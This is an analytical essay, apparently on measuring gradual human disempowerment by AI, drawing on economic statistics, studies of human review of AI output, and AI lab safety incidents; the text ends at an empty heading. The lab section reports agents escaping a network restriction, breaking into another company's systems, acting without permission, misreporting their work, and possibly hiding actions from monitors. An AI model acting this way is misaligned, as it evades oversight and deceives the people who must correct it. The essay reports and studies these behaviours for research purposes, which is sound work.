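*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that the neat questions in forecasting tournaments do not capture how messy real situations are. This objection applies to any question about human influence. The best remedy is probably to use clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is arriving. Peter Scoblic, who works on strategic foresight, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock propose this in an article quoted in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*.

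One question in such a cluster could test whether people can still get automated decisions reversed. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to an independent body when an online platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Platforms do not have to follow these rulings, but they have to report how often they do. More accurate AI should reduce the number of mistakes without making platforms less willing to correct those that remain.

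The question would be: **In 2032, will large online platforms carry out independent rulings against them less than two-thirds as often as they did in 2026?**

- The source is the platforms' published transparency reports, combined for the ten platforms with the most such rulings in 2026.
- The baseline is the share of rulings against them that these platforms carried out in 2026. If it was 60%, the question resolves Yes at anything below 40%.
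- The deadline is 30 June 2033, after the reports for 2032 come out.
- A platform that does not publish the figure for both years drops out. If fewer than five platforms remain, or if the rulings become legally binding, the question lapses.
- Three referees, whom both sides accept in advance, settle unclear cases.

Forecasters would answer the question as what Metaculus calls a conditional pair, once assuming that the EU's public database shows the platforms making at least 90% of their moderation decisions in 2032 without human involvement, and once assuming that it doesn't. If the share is below 90%, the result is not a test of heavy automation.

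This question has flaws too. Platforms already automate much of their moderation, so 2026 is not a pre-AI baseline. Owners might ignore more rulings because they disliked the law, which would fit a concentration of power in a few people at least as well as a loss of power to AI. A Yes would therefore be weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. A No could miss important influence by AI, which can change what people see by ranking posts without removing any.

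A No after heavy automation would still be more informative than a No on administrative disempowerment. Suppose a proponent puts the chance of a Yes under those conditions at 50%, and the chance is 15% if the benign account is right. A No would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to about 13%. If the proponent put the chance of a Yes at only 30%, the probability would fall to about 17%. Because the size of the update depends on this estimate, proponents should publish it before the 2032 figures come out.

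## Economic statistics and trends that began before AI

Official economic statistics go back decades, so they show how a measure moved before AI could have affected it. The most relevant are labour's share of output, household consumption and employment. Labour's share was falling long before modern AI, and employers began to favour experienced recruits over juniors months before ChatGPT came out. If those trends continue, they will fit the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, but they would probably have continued for a while even without AI.

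### Labour's share of output

Labour's share is the part of the value an economy produces that goes to people for their work. In the United States it has fallen since 2000, although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. The economist Nicholas Kaldor included this stability in a 1961 list of facts about economic growth, and it remained a fair description for decades. In the official series for businesses outside farming, labour's share was roughly 63% in 2000 and 57% in 2016. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reports a preliminary figure of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

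The 60% figure covers the whole economy, while the 54.1% figure comes from the business series, which leaves out farms, government and non-profits, so the difference between them does not measure a fall. The fall of about nine points since 2000 is calculated from the business series alone.

Labour's share depends on pay, productivity and prices:

labour's share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (price × output) = unit labour cost ÷ price,

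where unit labour cost is what a business pays its workers for each unit of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which publishes the series, reported that unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Hourly pay rose by 2.6% but fell by 3.3% after inflation, which implies that consumer prices were rising at about 6% a year. If the prices that businesses charged rose even a third as fast, labour's share fell again.

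None of this requires AI. Indeed Hiring Lab describes recent productivity growth as a recovery from a slump that followed a surge of hiring around 2022. Economists also have several explanations for the longer decline:

- **Market concentration.** A few very profitable firms with small payrolls win more of the sales. The national share can then fall even if every firm pays out the same fraction of its revenue in wages as before.
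- **Globalisation.** Firms move the work that needs the most labour abroad, and what stays behind relies more on machines.
- **Cheaper capital.** Falling prices for computers and machinery encourage firms to replace workers. This lowers labour's share only if firms switch readily. If machines become 10% cheaper and firms buy 5% more of them, total spending on machines falls by about 5%. If firms buy 20% more, it rises by 8%.
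- **Measurement.** Statisticians have to divide a self-employed plumber's income between pay and profit, and different methods give different trends. They have also begun to count software and research as investment, which raises measured output without raising measured pay.

These explanations will be hard to separate from AI in future data. AI is a kind of cheap capital, and it could increase market concentration if a few companies own the best systems. So even if concentration were shown to have caused a fall in the 2030s, AI could still have contributed to it.

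A proponent could reply that the earlier fall in labour's share of income was the start of the same process, with ordinary software doing slowly what AI will do faster. But if institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, that nine-point fall should already have made them at least slightly less responsive. Researchers can look for this effect now, though older trends in government responsiveness could obscure it. If they found no effect, a proponent would have to argue that institutions become less responsive only after a much larger fall.

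### How large a break would stand out

To say that AI lowered labour's share of income, researchers have to estimate what the share would have been without AI. They usually do this by extending an earlier trend, but the result depends heavily on which trend they choose.

The table starts from the 2016 share of 57%, so that the baseline excludes the pandemic. The share fell by about 0.375 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2016.

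| Assumption about a world without AI | Share in early 2026 | How the actual 54.1% compares | Share in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share stays at its 2016 level | 57% | 2.9 points lower | 57% |
| It falls at half its earlier speed | 55.1% | 1 point lower | 53.3% |
| It falls at its earlier speed | 53.3% | 0.8 points higher | 49.5% |

The same official figure is a sharp drop compared with the first baseline and a slight improvement compared with the last. All three baselines are reasonable. Someone who thinks globalisation caused most of the decline might expect it to level off as trade stops growing, while someone who blames market concentration might expect it to continue.

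The baselines for 2036 span more than seven points. Recessions and data revisions could easily add another two points of error at the lower end, so the share would have to fall below about 47% before it clearly stood out from the old trend. That would be a fall of seven points in ten years, nearly twice as fast as the earlier decline.

Past mistakes suggest a similar margin. By 2000, the share had declined only slightly in half a century, and most people would have projected a nearly flat line. Within 16 years, that projection would have been off by about six points, for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

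If the share fell in a straight line from 54.1% to the zero that Kulveit and colleagues describe by 2100, it would be about 47% in 2036, just low enough to notice. If it reached zero in 2150, it would be close to 50% in 2036, and nobody could distinguish the start of disempowerment from the earlier trend. A decline that started slowly and then accelerated would be even harder to detect, much as wages can rise for years before they collapse.

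Small changes in productivity growth are especially unreliable as evidence because recent figures keep being revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Since the output estimates did not change, this raised productivity growth for the whole business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. An AI effect of a tenth of a point reported before the revision would have been mostly statistical error.

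Researchers can't remove this uncertainty, but they could avoid choosing a convenient baseline after seeing the data. They could publish several baselines beforehand, test each on earlier decades, and count a result only if it falls outside all of them. Comparing countries is of limited help because rich countries are adopting AI at about the same time, so few can serve as a comparison for what would have happened without it.

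### Household consumption and employment

Kulveit and colleagues expect a falling labour share to reduce households' spending power unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Consumption has held fairly steady at about 70% of US GDP while labour's share of business output has fallen by nine percentage points. Besides wages, people spend dividends, pensions and benefits, and they can save less. This is mild evidence against a tight link between wages and consumption, although a labour share of 20% would be a much harder test.

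Steady consumption is not strong evidence that people still direct the economy, because someone else may decide what they consume. US statisticians count medical treatment as household consumption even when an employer's insurer or a government programme pays for it. Consumption could stay at 70% of GDP while people chose less and less of what they consumed.

A long fall in the consumption share would be harder to explain as benign automation. In the paper's most extreme version of relative disempowerment, nearly all economic activity goes into running AI systems, including building vast amounts of computing infrastructure. National accounts would record much of this construction as investment. An ordinary data centre boom would look the same at first, but companies that built data centres to serve people would eventually need people to buy something. If investment kept crowding out consumption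 for 15 years and households saw little benefit, it would become hard to believe that the boom was ordinary.

Employment figures show that most people have jobs so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month at firms present throughout the period studied. Employment in this sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

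A decline would not necessarily have meant a permanent loss of work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) distinguishes jobs at existing employers from jobs at new ones, using data on 84 US industries from 1978 to 1998, when computers were spreading through offices. It argues that job losses show up before job creation because much of the new work comes from firms that do not exist yet. The new employers kept about 80% of the jobs they started with. A study that follows only established firms could therefore exaggerate the damage, so finding no visible loss in those firms is somewhat more reassuring than it would otherwise be.

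### Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI

Economists try to avoid the baseline problem by comparing jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect only a little. They first give each occupation an exposure score. One widely used score is the fraction of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could help someone finish in half the time or less. Accountants, for example, score high and electricians score low.

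They then compare the two groups before and after AI arrived, a method called difference-in-differences. For workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

difference = −11% − 10% = −21 percentage points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues express this as a ratio. Employment in the exposed jobs was 0.89 of its starting level, and employment in the less exposed jobs was 1.10. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81, young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed jobs.

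This calculation measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. That is a strong assumption, because accountants and electricians differ in schooling, pay, sensitivity to interest rates and ability to work from home. Economists can check whether the groups moved together before 2022, but a new shock that hit one group harder could still distort the estimate.

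The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect employment in the comparison group. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead. Employment falls 10% in the first group and rises 10% in the second, a gap of 20 percentage points, even though everyone still has a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often people switched between more and less exposed occupations, but a graduate who never gets a first job in programming doesn't count as having switched. Total employment for this age group in their sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss.

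A more direct design compares firms that adopt AI, before and after adoption, with firms that don't. This measures actual use, which an exposure score doesn't, but firms choose whether to adopt. If growing firms buy AI first, AI will appear to create jobs. An adopting firm might also take customers from its rivals, so that it hires while the industry as a whole shrinks. And employers may stop recruiting before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work soon, which would place the drop in hiring in the "before" period.

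Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, score college majors instead, using the jobs that each major's graduates took before generative AI. People who chose their major years ago could not have been responding to ChatGPT, so this avoids one source of bias. The comparison still requires that graduates in, say, accounting and nursing would have had similar trends without generative AI.

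All these comparisons measure differences between groups, so they miss any change that affects every group equally. This limitation matters especially for gradual disempowerment. If AI weakened every worker's bargaining power equally, these comparisons would show no difference. An economist would need national figures to detect that change, and the baselines for those figures are uncertain.

### The dispute over young workers

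The fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI is the best-studied sign that AI may be replacing people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. By their current measure, the employment gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay has barely changed.

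Several findings suggest that AI contributed to the decline in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mainly have the AI do tasks from those where they mainly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. The pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. It also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and the decline is sharpest in the states that use Claude most.

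The case also weakens when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how many graduates work in each occupation, which shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment corrects an error if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, but it removes part of AI's real effect if AI is good at exactly what universities teach.

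The payroll sample also differs from national survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore not a national estimate, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it is not an estimate of AI's effect.

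Compared with the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by 13 points early in the pandemic. It then fell by about 5.4 points a year from mid-2020, losing all of that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Since then it has fallen by about another 17 points, or 4.8 points a year. Someone who extended the earlier decline would have roughly predicted the later one without knowing about ChatGPT.

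Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, which exposed jobs had reached by late 2022. This is a good argument against a temporary hiring boom as the whole explanation, but a weaker one against something that began in the pandemic and lasted, such as remote work.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work drove the fall in junior hiring more strongly than AI did. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and train, which makes them a worse investment. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with (the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77), so a study that measures only exposure to AI may pick up the effect of remote work.

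They tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. For each increase of one standard deviation in exposure, they estimated how far the share of new hires going to junior staff fell after 2022:

| | Exposure entered alone | Both exposures entered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.34 points | 0.41 points |
| Remote work | 1.69 points | 1.42 points |

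The estimated effect of AI shrinks by more than two-thirds when the calculation includes remote work, while the estimated effect of remote work changes little. Lambert and Schindler also found that, among employers with similar exposure to AI and remote work, those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later gave a smaller share of their openings to juniors.

The timing also supports explanations other than AI. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. AI could not have spread through most workplaces by then. According to Employ America, as late as September 2023 only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York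 Fed also found a link between remote work and young graduates' unemployment, and that AI did not explain the rise in that unemployment.

But Lambert and Schindler's comparison may favour remote work as the explanation. Their remote-work measure is based on what employers actually offered, while their AI measure is based on a judgement about what AI could do. When an analysis includes two overlapping causes, it tends to attribute too much of the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly bad to produce their result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect that the datasets explain the difference, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job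 titles to decide who was junior, while the payroll records give people's ages.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a simpler case against AI as the cause. Unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to have AI-exposed jobs. This is good evidence that something besides AI is weakening the job market. It doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap between more and less exposed jobs even in occupations that employ few graduates.

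Most likely, remote work or another pandemic-era change started the decline and AI has since added to it, by an amount nobody has yet measured well. Better evidence should come soon, because Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and AI has improved much faster since then than remote work has spread. If AI is replacing beginners, its effect in their joint calculation should grow each year. If that effect were still close to zero in 2030, after most large firms had used capable AI for several years, that would be strong evidence that AI was not causing the decline.

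### Why losing a job is different from losing influence

Even if AI had caused the whole 19% gap, that would support only the claim that AI replaces human labour. Showing that people were losing influence would also require evidence that institutions then paid less attention to the people replaced. Retired people have no wages and no employer to strike against, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. A laid-off accountant can still vote, sue and complain to a newspaper.

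Having a job also doesn't prove that a worker has influence. A claims officer who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as employed, and their wages add to labour's share of income, though the decisions might be the same without them.

The decline in junior hiring could also weaken human influence. Today's beginners are the people who could check or replace AI systems in 2040. If hospitals and law firms stop training them, those organisations may find it difficult to take decisions back from AI. This would be serious even if every young person found comfortable work elsewhere. Lambert and Schindler, however, think that firms can learn to train people remotely. If junior hiring recovered for that reason, it would be an ordinary correction of the kind the benign account predicts.

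A stable labour share would be more informative than a small fall. Suppose that by 2036 AI can do most office work well and cheaply, most firms use it for their main business, and labour still receives 54% of business output. The decline that began around 2000 would have stopped in the decade when AI should have accelerated it. If this outcome had a 15% chance under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and a 50% chance under the benign account, observing it would lower a 20% probability for the hypothesis to about 7%. It would count directly against the claim that AI makes human labour unnecessary, and indirectly against the consequences that are supposed to follow. If few firms had adopted AI, the same 54% would be almost no evidence either way.

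Kulveit and colleagues could reply that incomes are a poor guide to control, since dividends or state payments could keep them up while AI systems made the decisions. Suppose labour's share of output falls from 54% to 30% and the government pays households the missing 24 points. Households still receive the same share of output, but the government now provides 44% of what they used to earn from work, and it could stop the payments without losing any production. Households couldn't protect that money by threatening to stop work, so they would have to rely on votes, courts and goodwill.

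This reply explains why steady household incomes would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. It is a much weaker response to a steady labour share, because employers pay wages only when they want someone's work. A proponent would need to argue that the labour share was misleading, and it might be. It counts a chief executive's salary in the same way as a cleaner's, so a few hundred thousand very well-paid people could keep it steady while most workers became dispensable. Tracking the typical worker's pay would show whether this was happening. If labour's share held steady and typical pay kept up with output through years of heavy AI use, proponents could still argue only that people were being paid for work that no longer affected any decision.

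## Studies of human oversight in organisations under competition

Whether workers still influence decisions depends partly on what their employers let them overrule. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken workers' power to overrule AI, because companies that check its decisions closely would fall behind companies that don't. The best field study so far found that human review declined within a year at a software company trying to double its output. But no study described here shows a company losing customers because it kept checking AI's decisions.

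### What the claim predicts

The claim covers more than routine tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. The claim implies two things researchers could observe:

- Oversight falls fastest where competition is strongest. Online retailers with thin margins should drop human checks sooner than a water company with a local monopoly, if both have equally good AI.
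- Firms that keep strict oversight lose market share to firms that drop it.

A general decline in oversight would not be enough to confirm that competition weakens it, since a monopoly might also reduce oversight to save money. A decline among competing firms would not show that oversight had put any of them at a disadvantage either, because managers sometimes copy each other's mistakes.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents an economic model in which competition leads firms to automate more than would be best for them jointly, even though each can see that laid-off workers will spend less. Suppose each of ten equal firms can save $100 by automating, but each firm that does so reduces the group's total profits by $150 through lost spending. A firm that automates bears only $15 of the loss it causes, so it goes ahead. When all ten automate, each saves $100 but loses $150. The model concerns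 jobs rather than oversight, but the same reasoning would apply to any check that mainly protects people outside the firm.

### Code review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Engineers there submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit their use of AI tools.

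The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start, so the exact effect is uncertain, but output clearly rose a lot.

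Reviewers couldn't keep up. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

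These shares hide an increase in the total amount of human review. Combining them with the growth in volume gives rough totals:

commented on by a person: 3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7 times as many

no human review: 3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9 times as many.

People commented on about 70% more changes than before the surge, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Careful review also remained slow. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company regained its overall speed by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the period it approved some automatically.

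There was no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after submitting AI-written changes. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of changes left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. These measures cover failures that appear quickly. A security hole, or code that nobody on the staff understood, might go unnoticed for years.

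This is good evidence that human review can decline quickly when AI increases the amount of work to check. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the pressure came from an executive's target. The study covers one company and has no data on its customers or rivals. The decline could also fit the benign automation account, as a sensible division of labour in which AI checks the routine changes and people concentrate on the difficult ones. To test this, researchers would have to sort the changes by how much damage a mistake could do and see which ones people had stopped reading.

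Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human involvement. An owner who reads a change and merges it without comment may leave no record, so these figures probably overstate how often people skip review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings could be right if people skip many AI-written changes but question the rest more closely.

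Outside code review, many companies still closely supervise their AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The benign account predicts this, but so does the gradual disempowerment hypothesis if the agents weren't yet reliable enough to run for longer.

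### Whether reviewers catch errors

A company can have a person approve every action and still have little oversight. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), AI agents sometimes asked for permission to do more than their task required. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of 238 such requests (40%). Other participants wrote permission rules in advance. In an initial sample of 94 people, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions one at a time. Companies still have a reason to prefer general rules, because they take much less staff time.

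Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. No real hospital would keep a product that was wrong so often. With a better product, though, radiologists might check less and miss a larger share of its errors.

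The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The effect of extra work is relevant to any firm under time pressure.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates how misplaced trust can create more work for a firm than it saves. Reviewers checked briefs from an AI system that made errors in 30% of its drafts. When they knew the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one check against the source data. When they believed the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no check, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work, based on the experiment's assumption that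 each error that reached the client would add 600 minutes. The reviewers seem to have been language models rather than people, so the percentages are weak evidence about human staff. But every reviewer who looked up the relevant figure corrected it, so the errors got through because reviewers didn't look it up, and people could plausibly fail in the same way.

None of these experiments varied the amount of competition. A better test of the claim would have teams compete for customers, let each team choose how much to check, and see whether the careful teams lost.

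### How to measure effective oversight

Human oversight is effective when reviewers catch and correct wrong machine decisions. One way to measure this is to plant known errors among real decisions and count how many the reviewers correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking over time both this catch rate and how often reviewers overrule the machine relative to how often it is wrong.

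The rate at which people overrule AI is hard to interpret by itself:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of AI decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overrule, and f is the share of correct decisions that they overrule by mistake. Suppose AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A careful reviewer overrules exactly those 50. A careless one overrules 50 at random, which will include only two or three of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but planted errors would give the careful reviewer a catch rate of 100% and the careless one a catch rate of about 5%.

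A falling override rate can mean that the AI has improved rather than that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions. If the AI's errors fell from 50 to 10 per 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall from 5% to 1%. An override rate close to zero is worrying when audits show that the AI still makes many mistakes.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* warns, and people tend to overlook things that rarely appear. An auditor should therefore copy mistakes the system has really made and plant them about as often as they occur. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that reviewers need enough time and the authority to reject what they see. An audit should also count how many of the errors reviewers caught were then corrected, since reviewers have no influence if their objections are ignored.

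Incentives inside the firm also affect these measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether reviewers approve more as they get tired, and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from an approval. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment. Planted errors would have shown whether more of those reviewers read every line or only glanced at the title.

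### The AI laboratories

AI companies compete fiercely and know a lot about the risks of their own products, so they are a natural place to look for evidence that competition weakens human oversight. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to less time for governance and a weaker role for ethical oversight. Case studies can show that this happens, but not how often.

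The clearest example in favour of the claim is Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The company's restraint now depends on its rivals' position, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But a company can weaken a promise and still check its systems carefully.

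OpenAI's behaviour later that year is partial evidence to the contrary. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. OpenAI accepted these costs and delays while competing with Anthropic for business customers.

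Much of this monitoring is automatic. Classifiers inspect the models' activity, automated investigators look into anything suspicious, and staff deal with likely serious violations. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. People designed this system and can stop what it finds, but they see only what it passes on. Planting violations would be a good way to test whether it passes on enough.

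On 20 September an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had sometimes acted without permission and misreported what it had done.

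OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had used AI agents to attack its own defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

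Shelving the model did not visibly ruin OpenAI's position. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months later. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that the new model cost developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and, in OpenAI's own tests, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at multi-step professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its stock market listing to the following year.

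These events are only mild evidence against the idea that competition prevents a firm from stopping, because 11 days is a short time and OpenAI had reasons to stop besides its own caution. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Florida wanted to bar new models without extra safeguards, and an Australian inquiry into OpenAI's unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since customers would have had little use for an agent that lied about its work. The evidence would be much stronger if a laboratory held back a finished model for a year while a rival sold an equally good one, and the laboratory then won its customers back.

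### Why firms might keep people in charge

Checking AI's decisions is not always a competitive disadvantage. A human check pays for itself when

e × c × s × D > r,

where e and c are the error and catch rates as before, D is the harm an error causes, s is the share of that harm the firm has to pay for, and r is the cost of the check. Suppose AI gets 1% of loan decisions wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, each mistake does €1,000 of harm, and a check costs €4. The check prevents €6 of harm on average. A lender that bears all of the harm will keep it. A lender that bears half saves only €3 and will drop it, although borrowers and lender together would be better off with it.

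Liability rules preserve oversight by making firms with poor checks pay for their mistakes, provided injured customers can sue and win. An insurer that covers AI errors would have a reason to ask what share of errors a firm's checks catch before setting the premium, much as fire insurers ask about sprinklers. Customers can add to the pressure by leaving after a bad experience if they can tell which firm caused it. The law can also require checks even when they are unprofitable. It is uncertain how strongly these pressures will apply to AI, and competition could weaken some of them if companies lobby for looser rules.

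The same calculation shows why some oversight will probably disappear even if people remain in charge. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the check would prevent only €3 of harm and still cost €4, so dropping it would be sensible. A decline in checking is therefore more worrying when errors are still common or decisions are hard to undo.

Firms can also compete by making oversight cheaper. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. A firm that chose the second system could review about a quarter fewer cases without lowering reliability.

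Some managers may adopt AI faster if they can overrule it, so human oversight could encourage the use of AI as well as slow it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had participants run competing firms in a laboratory game, where they could hand pricing to a self-learning algorithm. Participants delegated more when they could override its decisions. The algorithm tended to keep prices high by colluding, but the results suggested that human involvement could make the market more competitive. However, the players had little reason to fear being driven out of business.

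### The EU's human oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act will give researchers a rare chance to compare human oversight before and after a law requires it. High-risk AI systems will have to let people understand, overrule and stop them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law also requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

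Both dates are later than the EU originally planned. If lawmakers delayed because they feared falling behind other countries, that would be slight evidence of competitive pressure. They also had a practical reason to delay, because the technical standards were not ready.

A useful study would start in 2027, before the duties do, by planting errors in the work of firms that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. It would repeat the measurement every year until about 2032, and do the same at similar firms in countries without such a law. With invented numbers, suppose reviewers catch 50% of planted errors everywhere in 2027. Five years later the rate is 60% in the EU and 35% elsewhere:

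difference = (60 − 50) − (35 − 50) = 25 percentage points.

That result would suggest that the law works and that oversight decays without it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The figure for countries without the law matters most, because if it stayed at 50% through five years of heavy AI use and strong competition, firms would have kept effective oversight without anyone forcing them to. That would be a serious problem for the claim.

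The law could also show whether firms lose customers because of oversight. The evidence would come mainly from markets outside the EU, since rivals inside it face the same duties. Some European companies sell both applicant-screening software, which is high-risk, and payroll software, which usually isn't. If their screening products lost market share in Brazil or Canada after 2027 while their payroll products didn't, oversight would be a likely cause. If the companies sold a version of the screening software abroad without the human checks, that would also suggest the checks were a burden.

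This test could go wrong in several ways. Firms may change their practices before the deadline, so a baseline from late 2027 could be too late. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market until their makers change them significantly, so its effect will be gradual. A company may also meet the duty on paper by appointing someone who approves everything. Counting appointed overseers would make such a company look fully compliant, which is the reason to measure catch rates.

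### What would count against the claim

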